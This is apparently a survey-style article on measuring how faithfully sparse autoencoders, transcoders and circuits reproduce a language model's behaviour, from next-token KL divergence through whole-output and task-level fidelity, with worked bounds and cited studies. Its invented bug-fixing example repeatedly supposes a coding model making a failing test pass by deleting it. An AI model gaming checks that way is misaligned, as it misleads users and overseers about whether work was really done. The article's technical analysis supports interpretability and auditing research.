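# Next-token, generation-level and task-level fidelity in tests of language-model interpretations

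## What is compared when an interpretation stands in for part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe the computation inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. For a large language model, the description might be a list of the concepts active at some layer, or a diagram of the connections among the few parts that produce a given answer. A readable description can still be wrong, so researchers test it by replacing part of the model with the description and checking whether the model still predicts the same next words. In this comparison, the *original model* is the unchanged language model, and the *interpreted model* is the same network with an interpretation standing in for one or more of its internal parts.

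This test evaluates predictions of one word at a time, usually on existing passages. People often want to know about longer outputs, such as the answer, program or series of actions that a language model produces when nobody is supplying the text. Few researchers have let an interpreted model write at length, so judging whether a good result on this test also holds for longer outputs depends partly on theory, starting with how a model produces text.

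### From a text to a finished output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of choosing them: an algorithm starts from single characters, merges the pair that most often stands side by side into a new unit, and repeats the merging until it has a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand units. The model turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. If h is the vector at one position when the layer begins, then

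h′ = h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Attention carries information over from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at a single position. Since both parts only ever add to a running total, researchers call that total the residual stream. Any vector inside the network, in the residual stream or elsewhere, is an activation.

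After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which are the model's probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the whole computation, from text to probabilities.

To get an output, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster generation, lists the common adjustments to the random draw: a temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution, and cut-offs that keep only the likeliest tokens. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. This is free-running generation, and one output of it is a rollout. Bachmann and Nagarajan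 (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x as a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens that the model has already produced.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

The obvious units of explanation, single neurons, are hard to read. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline,

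z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary, z holds the weight of each entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, in the hope that each remaining one will match a concept with a name. A larger λ makes z sparser but the reconstruction worse.

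A *transcoder* is built almost like an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and is trained to approximate the MLP's output, minimising ‖MLP(h′) − TC(h′)‖² plus the same kind of penalty. It redescribes a step of the computation, whereas an SAE redescribes what is present at one point in the network, so a transcoder is the more natural tool for tracing how one concept leads to another. *Per-layer* transcoders each approximate one MLP, while a *cross-layer* transcoder takes the input of one MLP and contributes to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders and called the result a *replacement model*. The term now covers any model in which an interpretation replaces many or all layers of one type.

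A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim is enough to produce some behaviour. The components can be attention heads, neurons, or the dictionary entries of SAEs and transcoders. Researchers usually propose a circuit for one narrow task, whereas an SAE is meant to work on any text.

### Splicing the interpretation in

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, diagram the substitution for an SAE. In order, it goes like this:

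1. Run a text through the original model and store its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run the same text again, as far as the layer that the SAE describes.
3. Give the activation x at each position to the SAE, which returns x̂.
4. Write x̂ over x and let the remaining layers, which are untouched, finish the pass.
5. Compare the new probabilities with the stored ones.

For a transcoder, the researcher adds TC(h′) to the residual stream in place of MLP(h′). In a replacement model this happens at every layer, so later transcoders receive inputs that earlier ones have slightly distorted. For a circuit, the researcher instead leaves the circuit alone and overwrites everything outside it, for instance with average activations from other texts.

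Step 5 could be done on the activations themselves, by measuring the distance between x and x̂, but that distance doesn't show whether the error affects something the later layers need or something they ignore. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore reports two numbers for each interpretation, one for the quality of the reconstruction and one for the effect on the model's predictions, which is the one that matters here.

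After splicing in the reconstruction x̂, a researcher can add back the part of x that the interpretation fails to reproduce, the *error term* e = x − x̂. Since x̂ + e = x, the computation is then exactly the same as before. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes on this basis between a full replacement model, which runs on the reconstructions alone, and a local one, which keeps the original MLP outputs by correcting for the error. A local replacement model has to be left out of the comparison because it agrees with the original by construction on the prompt it was built for, whether or not the interpretation is good.

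### Four scores for one prediction

Suppose a user reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list and asks a model to fix the bug. The model can run commands on the user's computer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the vocabulary has only three tokens: *test* (run the test suite), *edit* (change the file) and *stop*. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next token | Original model | Interpreted model | Activation set to zero |
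|---|---|---|---|
| test | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| edit | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| stop | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

**Cross-entropy** measures how well a model predicts a text. Over N predictions it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next:

CE = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | text so far)

If the text continues with *test*, the original model's loss at this position is −ln 0.50 = 0.693 nats and the interpreted model's is −ln 0.40 = 0.916 nats. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this rise of 0.223 nats the splice cost. If the text continued with *edit* instead, the same splice would lower the loss by 0.223 nats. Cross-entropy compares each model with the text, so an interpreted model can differ from the original and have a lower loss.

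**KL divergence** compares the two models with each other and needs no correct answer:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here p is the original model's next-token distribution and q is the interpreted model's. Swapping them generally changes the divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0, or about 0.022 nats. This is also the average increase in loss from the splice when the next token is drawn from the original model. The loss rises by 0.223 nats with probability 0.5, falls by the same amount with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays the same.

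**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. At this position the original model's top token is *test* and the interpreted model's is *edit*, so it counts as a disagreement, although the KL divergence is small. At other positions the probabilities could shift a good deal without changing the top token, and top-1 agreement would not reflect the shift.

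**Loss recovered** puts the cross-entropy on a scale, by asking how much worse things would be with no interpretation there at all. The researcher deletes the activation, commonly by setting it to zero, and computes

loss recovered = (CE deleted − CE interpreted) / (CE deleted − CE original)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the same quantity in another form and notes that an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0 per cent and a perfect reconstruction scores 100. With the activation at zero, the loss on *test* is −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the interpretation recovers (2.996 − 0.916) / (2.996 − 0.693), or 90 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to replace an activation with the batch average, which does less damage. If the probability of *test* then fell only to 0.25, the same interpretation would score 68 per cent, so a loss-recovered figure means little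 without the baseline.

Researchers average all of these over many positions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, computes loss recovered on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, held out from SAE training.

### Given text, generated text and three levels of fidelity

All four scores normally come from a *fixed-text test*, in which both models read prewritten text and neither model's predictions affect what it reads next. Another common name is teacher forcing, a term from the training of recurrent networks, where supplying the true sequence keeps the network's errors from carrying forward. The test is popular largely because it is convenient. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes that one forward pass yields the predictions for a whole prewritten answer, while free-running generation needs a new prediction for each token. A fixed-text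 test also involves no random draws, so repeating it on the same text gives the same score.

*Next-token fidelity* is how closely the interpreted model's next-token probabilities match the original's when both read the same given text. For the bug, a researcher would take a finished transcript in which a model runs the tests, sees the failure, opens the file, adds a check for the empty list, runs the tests again and reports. Both models would read it, and the researcher would compare their probabilities at each position. At the position in the table, the interpreted model leans towards *edit*, and the researcher records a difference of 0.022 nats. At the next position, the transcript both models read already contains *test*, so the score doesn't measure what the interpreted model would have done after editing first.

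*Generation-level fidelity* is how closely the two models' distributions over whole outputs match when each model continues from its own tokens. Both models now start with only the bug report, and the tool's replies are added to each model's text. The researcher wants to compare P(y | x) for the original model with Q(y | x) for the interpreted one. There are too many possible transcripts to list, so the researcher samples many rollouts from each model and compares, say, how often they begin with the tests, how long they run and what they contain.

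The answer depends heavily on the decoding rule. With random draws from the table, about 50 in 100 of the original model's rollouts start with the tests, compared with 40 in 100 of the interpreted model's. Under greedy decoding, all of the original model's rollouts start with the tests and none of the interpreted model's do. Random draws also create a *noise floor*, because even two batches of rollouts from the original model will not match exactly.

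*Task-level fidelity* is how closely task results match, such as correct answers, refusals, tool calls and finished work. Here the researcher checks whether the function now handles an empty list and the rest of the test suite still passes. Other useful checks are whether the model left other files unchanged and whether it made the failing test pass by deleting it. Two models can write quite different repairs that both work, in which case task-level fidelity is high even though the transcripts hardly match. Conversely, two transcripts may differ by only one character in a file path, but only one of them fixes the bug.

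If the two models gave identical next-token probabilities after every possible text, the product formula would make their output distributions identical, and with the same tools and decoding rule they would do equally well on every task. A real test can show only that the probabilities are close on a sample of texts. This doesn't guarantee similar outputs or task performance, mainly because small differences can accumulate as an output gets longer and the interpreted model may generate text unlike any in the sample.

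All three levels concern behaviour, so none of them shows that the interpretation works the way the original part does. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may predict outputs accurately while computing them differently from the original part, a point it credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. An interpreted model could therefore pass at all three levels and still be wrong about the mechanism, though one that failed at all three would be hard to defend as an account of it.

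How much fidelity an interpretation needs depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) justify their early work on SAEs by the danger of deploying systems whose reasons people do not understand, including future systems that might deceive them. They hope to make models more transparent and easier to steer. Researchers have since applied such tools to agents, which are models that act over many steps; *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders to trace the circuits behind an agent's memory. Next-token fidelity on a particular prompt may be all the behavioural evidence needed to explain why a particular word follows it. But an auditor who studies the interpreted model and concludes that the original will not delete a failing test at any point in an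 hour's work on someone's code is predicting rollouts and their results.

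## How small next-token differences add up over a long output

The probability of a whole output is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A researcher can therefore add up the differences between two models' log probabilities for each token, and ask how large the total can get before the interpreted model could behave differently on a task.

### From a product to a sum

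Take P(y | x) and Q(y | x), the probabilities of an output under the original and the interpreted model, and their next-token distributions p and q. For any single output,

ln [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] = Σₜ ln [p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The KL divergence between the two models' whole outputs is the average of the left side over outputs that the original model writes. On the right side, hold the first t − 1 tokens fixed and average over the next one. That gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point in the text. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the chain rule:

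KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from P

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) state this result for outputs of a fixed length in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. It also holds for outputs of different lengths if we pad the shorter ones with a dummy token that both models predict with certainty, because that token adds zero to the total. A tool's reply also adds zero, because the tool responds to the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it.

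The chain rule is exact, so it holds for large differences as well as small ones, even when the errors at different tokens aren't independent. If the interpreted model gives zero probability to something the original might write, the sum is infinite.

In the invented bug-fixing example, the two models differed by 0.022 nats on the first action, where the original model chose *test* half the time, *edit* 40 per cent of the time and *stop* otherwise. Suppose that on the second action they differ by 0.03 nats after *test*, by 0.20 nats after *edit*, and not at all after *stop*. The divergence over both actions is then

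0.022 + 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.117 nats

A researcher who scored only a finished transcript that begins with *test* would get 0.022 + 0.03 = 0.052 nats, less than half the true figure.

### Whose texts the average must cover

The chain rule averages over texts that the original model writes in answer to the prompts of interest. A score on web pages averages the same kind of term over different texts, so it may be higher or lower than the average over the model's own texts, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. A score at the last position of a prompt gives only the first term of the sum.

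A fixed-text test can still give the right average if the texts are the original model's own rollouts. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes an efficient way to do this. The researcher samples outputs from the original model, runs both models on them, and computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. A cruder method uses only the sampled token. At the first action of the bug fix, the cruder method would return 0.223, −0.223 or 0 nats depending on the token sampled, while the exact sum is always 0.022 nats. Both methods are right on average, but the exact one needs fewer samples.

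So it is possible to measure the divergence between whole outputs without ever letting the interpreted model write. The result is only one of two divergences, however. The other swaps the models:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σₜ E[ KL( q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from Q

Estimating KL(Q ‖ P) requires texts from the interpreted model, Q, and no number of rollouts from the original, P, can replace them. KL(Q ‖ P) and KL(P ‖ Q) can differ a lot. Suppose the interpreted model falls into endless repetition in 5 per cent of its outputs, the original does so once in a million, and the models are otherwise alike. KL(P ‖ Q) is then about 0.051 nats for the whole output. A researcher who sampled a few thousand rollouts from the original would probably never see an endless repetition, and could not tell where the missing probability had gone. KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.49 nats, nearly ten times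 as much, and a few dozen rollouts from the interpreted model would probably include one.

### What the total guarantees about a task score

To get from divergence to task results, we use the total variation between P and Q, which is half the sum of |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)| over all outputs y. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the two models never produce the same output. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use it to compare the rollouts of two models in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*.

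Take any way of scoring outputs between 0 and 1, such as whether the repaired function works. The two models' average scores can't differ by more than the total variation. To see this, try to design the score that separates them most. It gives 1 to every output that the original model writes more often than the interpreted one, and 0 to all the others, and the gap it produces is exactly the total variation. Pinsker's inequality then connects this with KL divergence:

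change in average score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

Xu and colleagues take the same route from the divergence between whole outputs to the rewards that a learned model can earn.

If the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token, less than half of the difference on the first action of the bug fix, it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound of √(10/2), or about 2.24, which is no help because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences, but its bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is 0.99998 here, almost the largest change possible.

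To guarantee that the score changes by at most 5 percentage points, a researcher needs √(KL/2) ≤ 0.05. The KL divergence over the whole output can then be at most 0.005 nats, or an average of 0.000005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The table gives the guaranteed limit on the change in score, in percentage points, for other combinations.

| Average KL per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
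|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 7.1 | 70.7 | none | none |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.7 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| 0.000005 nats | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

For a fixed divergence per token, the limit on how much an outcome's probability can differ grows with the square root of the output's length. An output 100 times as long has a limit 10 times as large, until the limit reaches 100 percentage points and no longer rules out any difference. At 0.01 nats per token, a researcher can't guarantee that the difference stays within 5 points, even for an output of one token.

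### A single decision in a long output

An average over tokens also conceals where the divergence lies. Suppose the two models agree exactly on 999 tokens out of 1,000. At the remaining one, the original model goes on to repair the function with probability 0.99 and deletes the failing test with probability 0.01. The interpreted model has these probabilities the other way round. The divergence at that token is

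0.99 ln (0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln (0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats

and the average over the output is 0.0045 nats per token. That is less than half the average in the previous example, yet the share of honest repairs falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. If a researcher reported only the average, nobody could distinguish this interpreted model from one that is slightly off at every token. Comparisons of other nearly identical models supply real cases of single tokens that decide an output.

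Greedy decoding can turn a far smaller difference into a different text. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 51 per cent and another 49 per cent, and the interpreted model reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.02 × ln(51/49), or about 0.0008 nats. If the models differ only at this position in a 1,000-token output, the average is 0.0000008 nats per token, well inside the limit for the 5-point guarantee. When tokens are sampled at random, this difference can change a score by at most 2 points, so the guarantee holds. Under greedy decoding, the two models always choose different tokens at this position, and everything after it continues from a different text.

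The guarantee applies to the distributions from which the program samples. Greedy decoding turns the original model's 51–49 split into 100–0 and the interpreted model's 49–51 split into 0–100, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Lowering the temperature has a less extreme effect. At a temperature of 0.1, the 51–49 split sharpens to about 60–40, and the divergence rises from 0.0008 to 0.079 nats, a factor of about 100. Keeping only the most likely tokens can also make the divergence infinite, if the cut-off removes a token from the interpreted model's list that the original might still pick. So if a researcher computes the divergence from the models' unadjusted probabilities, the guarantee covers only outputs sampled from those probabilities.

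### When one error leads to the next

The divergence per token, which the argument so far has taken as given, may itself grow over a long output. An interpreted model that makes an odd choice must continue from it, and may match the original less closely on text that the original would rarely write. These errors accumulate from token to token, in addition to any that build up from layer to layer within one forward pass.

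The best-known analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that standard learning theory assumes test situations resemble the training ones, whereas an imitator's own actions determine the situations it meets next. They showed that errors can therefore compound. If the imitator errs with average probability ε in situations that the expert produces, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps.

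Suppose a model runs 100 commands and has a 0.1 per cent chance of moving to the wrong directory at each one. If it recovers at once, it loses 0.1 commands on average. If every later command fails too, it loses about 4.9. Over 200 commands without recovery it loses about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

This worst case depends on several assumptions. The error rate is known only for situations the expert encounters, and the analysis allows the imitator to fail at every step after it leaves them. Each step also has its own loss, between 0 and 1, and these losses are added up. Adding them suits a robot that should stay on a path throughout much better than a program that is graded once, at the end. For the program, the loss can't exceed the probability of making any error, which is at most Tε, a bound that grows in proportion to length. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 1,000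 tokens, even this milder bound reaches 1, the maximum loss, and so gives no guarantee.

Training methods for language models raise the same difficulty, since the model that wrote the training outputs usually differs a little from the one being trained. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical quadratic bounds are useless for long outputs and derives tighter ones, some by adding KL divergences and others by adding total variations. With 0.01 nats at each of 10 tokens, converting each token's divergence with Pinsker's inequality and then adding allows a change of 71 percentage points, while adding first and converting once allows 22. But all the paper's bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which an average over sample texts doesn't determine.

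Xu and colleagues seem at first to contradict the quadratic result. They study a learner that must imitate a source of text using models from a limited set, none of which is exactly right. They ask how much worse the learner's choice will be than the best model in the set. Rohatgi and colleagues had found in 2025 that, for methods which a computer can run in reasonable time, this factor may grow in proportion to length. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Xu and colleagues show that with KL divergence the factor stays constant:

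KL of the learned model ≲ (1 + c) × KL of the best model in the set + sampling error

where c is any small positive number. Squared Hellinger distance has a fixed maximum, so a long series of per-token distances can add up to far more than the distance between the whole outputs. The chain rule for KL divergence has no such slack, and Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier growth to the choice of measure. The sampling error, which comes from having only n training texts, does grow with length, and they prove that no method can avoid this, though more texts reduce it.

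Their theorem limits amplification, but differences still add up over tokens. The best model's divergence is itself a sum over tokens, and Xu and colleagues say that it typically grows with length. If the best available interpretation is off by 0.01 nats per token, it is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The theorem also covers models that learn by maximising the probability of the training texts, whereas SAEs and transcoders normally learn to reconstruct activations from a few dictionary entries. The theorem therefore does not apply to them directly, although the chain rule does.

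### Exposure bias

For language models, this problem is usually called *exposure bias*. In training, a model predicts each token from real text, but in use it predicts from its own output. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) argued that predicting from real text in training follows from the chain rule and the aim of assigning the training texts high probability. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly this way, and would then have no exposure bias. Schmidt saw what people call exposure bias as a failure to generalise to unfamiliar text, and noted that earlier attempts to detect it directly had found nothing significant.

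The same reasoning applies to an interpreted model, but it is hard to know how that model behaves after texts that only it tends to write. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) makes this difficulty explicit for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". It bounds exposure bias by a weighted average of the student's deviations on the teacher's texts, plus a quadratic term. The proof requires that the teacher's texts cover those reached by the models along the way from teacher to student. If the original model is the teacher and the interpreted model is the student, a test on the original's rollouts can't show that this condition holds.

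### Two measurements of accumulation

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by having GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the outputs ran up to 512 tokens. Since nobody knows the true distribution of human text, they used a second copy of GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, as the standard of comparison. At each position in the first model's outputs, they measured how far its next-token distribution diverged from the second model's. They then divided the sum of these divergences by the average divergence per token on text that the first model had not written. Without accumulation, this ratio would equal the length of the output.

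The accumulated divergence grew faster than the length of the output, at a rate the researchers describe as near-quadratic. It exceeded the simple sum of per-token differences by 61 per cent with greedy decoding, 39 per cent with ordinary random draws, and 25 per cent with a slightly raised temperature. Greedy outputs also tended to become repetitive, and one repeated a sentence about a broken blockade until the text ended. Perplexity, a standard score calculated on fixed text as the exponential of the cross-entropy, correlated almost perfectly with the divergence per token on given text (0.9997), but only weakly with the accumulated divergence per token of generated text (0.40).

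The error curve is near-quadratic in shape but stays far below the theoretical limit. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows 512 times the error that simple addition would give, whereas an excess of 61 per cent is only about 1.6 times. Some of that excess may also come from the second model, which was trained on no more endlessly repeated sentences than the first. GPT-2 is small and old, and an interpretation may disturb a model differently from extra training on Wikipedia. The study is good evidence that a fixed-text score can miss accumulation, but its percentages don't apply to interpreted models.

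The measure would carry over easily to interpreted models. *DistillLens* (2026) applies it to a student and its teacher, so the reference is a known model instead of a stand-in for human writing. For an interpreted model, one would sample its rollouts, compute the original's next-token probabilities on them, add up KL(p ‖ q) over the tokens of each rollout, and compare the total with the one from the original's own rollouts. This comparison shows whether the interpreted model departs further from the original on texts it generated than on texts the original generated. The result does not equal either of the two divergences between whole outputs, because the texts come from the interpreted model and the reference probabilities from the original.

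Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) made a second measurement in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, using a 78.5-million-parameter model of the orders and cancellations that traders send to a stock exchange. The model writes each message as 26 tokens. For each of 4,096 stretches of market data from early 2026, it received 500 real messages and generated the next 500. They compared how often each token occurred at each position in the real and generated continuations, using KL divergence scaled by how varied the real tokens were. This divergence grew by a factor of 3.1 from the first 25 messages to the last 25, while the divergence between two sets of real data stayed flat.

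These figures compare how often a token occurs at a given position, whatever came before it, so they aren't terms of the chain rule. A model could match every frequency and still combine the tokens wrongly. The figures also compare a model with a market, not with another model. They do show that a generator drifts as more of its input comes from its own output.

Bismuth and colleagues then trained the model further against a second network, which learned to tell generated messages from real ones. The divergence grew 2.3-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The model's loss on fixed text rose by 0.10 per cent, so a researcher choosing between the two versions by that loss would have picked the one that drifted more. Using the same amount of computation for additional ordinary next-token training did not reduce the drift. Comparing growth alone can also be misleading. Another training method slowed growth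 even further, but that version started 75 per cent further from the real data and was about as far away as the original model after the 500 messages.

The extra training made rollouts more realistic but had no detectable effect on a practical task, predicting whether the price would rise, fall or stay level over the next 100 to 1,000 messages. Bismuth and colleagues point out that prices are barely predictable, so there was little accuracy to gain or lose.

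### Different texts with the same result

The guarantees above cover the worst possible scoring rule, but the scoring in real tasks is usually much less sensitive to small differences. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens is a choice between two interchangeable forms, such as two spellings of a word. The original model picks the first form half the time, and the interpreted model picks it 57 per cent of the time. The two models then diverge by about 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in all. The total variation between their outputs is about 0.97, so someone who counted the spellings could tell which model wrote an output almost every time. A reader who checked only whether the answer was correct would find no difference.

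Ten nats could also arise from a rare kind of output. If one answer in 100 is in a language that the interpretation handles badly, with a loss of 1 nat per token, and the other 99 are unaffected, the average over answers of 1,000 tokens is again 10 nats, but no score can change by more than 1 point. Deleting the failing test added less than half as many nats and changed the result almost every time.

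Ran-Milo and colleagues give a mathematical example of two models that reach the same answers in different ways. In their task, the model is given the links of two separate chains in any order, along with a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. They prove that a one-layer transformer can follow the links directly to the end and be right with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They also construct an equally accurate one that mostly steps backwards and only occasionally forwards, and so can take arbitrarily many steps along the correct chain before reaching the end. Since one model's rollouts are nearly always short and the other's nearly always long, the total variation distance between their rollout distributions is close to 1. Task-level fidelity can therefore be almost perfect even when generation-level fidelity is close to zero.

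Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, presents a theory of long outputs that tolerates differences that don't affect the task. He measures the distance between a generated text and a target by what the task requires, for example the number of failed tests. Many programs can meet the same specification, and a paraphrase adds no distance if the measure is based on meaning. Errors start to accumulate only when the model produces text from which it can no longer reach the target.

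He also argues that an error does more damage when later tokens depend strongly on earlier ones. Most dependencies in code are short, so an error should stay local, while an early word in a poem can constrain everything that follows. This is plausible, but his theorem gives it little support, because the limit he proves allows reliability to fall exponentially with length whether a task's dependencies are short or long. He also measured dependencies only within stretches of 32 tokens, which are too short to include a file name that a program uses again several pages later.

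Majumdar's assumptions are also pessimistic in one way, because they rule out later tokens correcting an earlier error without an outside check. A coding model that runs the tests, reads the failure and tries again has something like that check. How much it helps depends on which errors it can detect. A test suite will expose a wrong file name, but it will pass if the model has deleted the failing test.

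## What scores on fixed text show and what they hide

To add up differences over an output, a researcher needs the average KL divergence per token on text that the original model writes. Published evaluations of SAEs and transcoders seldom report this. They usually report the rise in cross-entropy, the loss recovered or the accuracy of the reconstructed activations, averaged over existing text. Each of these scores can be excellent even when the model's predictions change substantially.

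### How 98 per cent of the loss can be too little

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the activations there with the SAE's reconstructions, the loss recovered was 98.2 per cent. But they estimated that training a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with this single SAE inserted would take about 10 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4.

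Both figures describe the same loss. The residual stream at that point holds everything that the earlier layers have contributed, so setting it to zero wrecks the predictions, and almost any reconstruction does far better. Rearranging the formula for loss recovered gives

loss added by the splice = (1 − loss recovered) × loss added by deletion

Suppose deletion adds 10 nats per token to the loss. A loss recovered of 98.2 per cent then means the splice adds 0.18 nats per token, and 95 per cent means it adds 0.5. An increase of 0.5 nats means the model gives the true next token about 61 per cent of the probability it gave before, on a geometric average over tokens. Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so even an increase of 0.18 nats can cancel the benefit of most of the computation used to train a model.

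The comparison with a smaller training run gives a better sense of scale, but it doesn't measure ability. Two models can have the same average loss and make their mistakes on different tokens, so GPT-4 with the SAE inserted might perform tasks differently from a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Gao and colleagues also used contexts of only 64 tokens, too short to test whether the interpreted model can use information from several pages earlier. There seems to be no newer measurement of this kind. Shu and colleagues repeated the figure in their 2025 survey and added that nobody had adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect the text a model generates.

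*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) avoids deletion and divides the added loss by the original model's loss, but the resulting percentage depends on how predictable the text is. If the original model's loss is 2 nats, an extra 0.18 nats is a rise of 9 per cent. On very predictable text, where the original model's loss might be 0.2 nats, the same 0.18 nats would be a rise of 90 per cent.

Loss recovered also barely distinguishes one interpretation from another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs that use from about 107 to 1,924 dictionary entries per token, and all of them have a loss recovered between 0.979 and 0.997. One trained on a hundredth as much data as the others scores 0.995. Scores for how well automatic descriptions fit the dictionary entries vary more, from 0.65 to 0.84, and the highest belongs to the SAE with the lowest loss recovered.

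*C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs to be more consistent across texts, reports a loss recovered of at least 1 for all but one type of SAE. A score above 1 means the interpreted model predicts the passages better than the original does, so its behaviour has changed even though the score looks perfect or better.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the actual next token. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.2, a second token 0.7 and a third 0.1, and the interpreted model swaps the last two probabilities. The loss at this position doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 7, or about 1.17 nats, and the two models give the highest probability to different tokens.

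Some researchers therefore prefer KL divergence, because they think a faithful interpretation should preserve all the probabilities. Others doubt that every difference needs to be explained. If the original model gives the true token more probability than the interpreted model does, it has probably learned something that the interpretation misses. But a difference in the probabilities of the wrong tokens may be an accident of training, and reproducing it would make the interpretation more complicated without explaining much about the model.

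Defenders of KL reply that the divergence weights each term by the original model's probability, so changes to tokens that model gives very low probability contribute little. They add that researchers sometimes want to explain a confident mistake, in which case the wrong tokens are the ones that matter. Neither point determines how many nats of difference to dismiss as noise. The right threshold may also vary with the model, since a very capable one could lose much of its internal structure and still get most common tokens right.

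KL divergence is the better choice for long outputs. Free-running generation has no true next token, and if two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 swap values, the model writes different text, whether or not anyone thinks the swap is worth explaining. The choice matters less when the original model sampled the text, because the two scores then agree on average. They differ on text from other sources, which most evaluations use.

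### Accurate activations and accurate predictions

Many papers also report how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x, as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²
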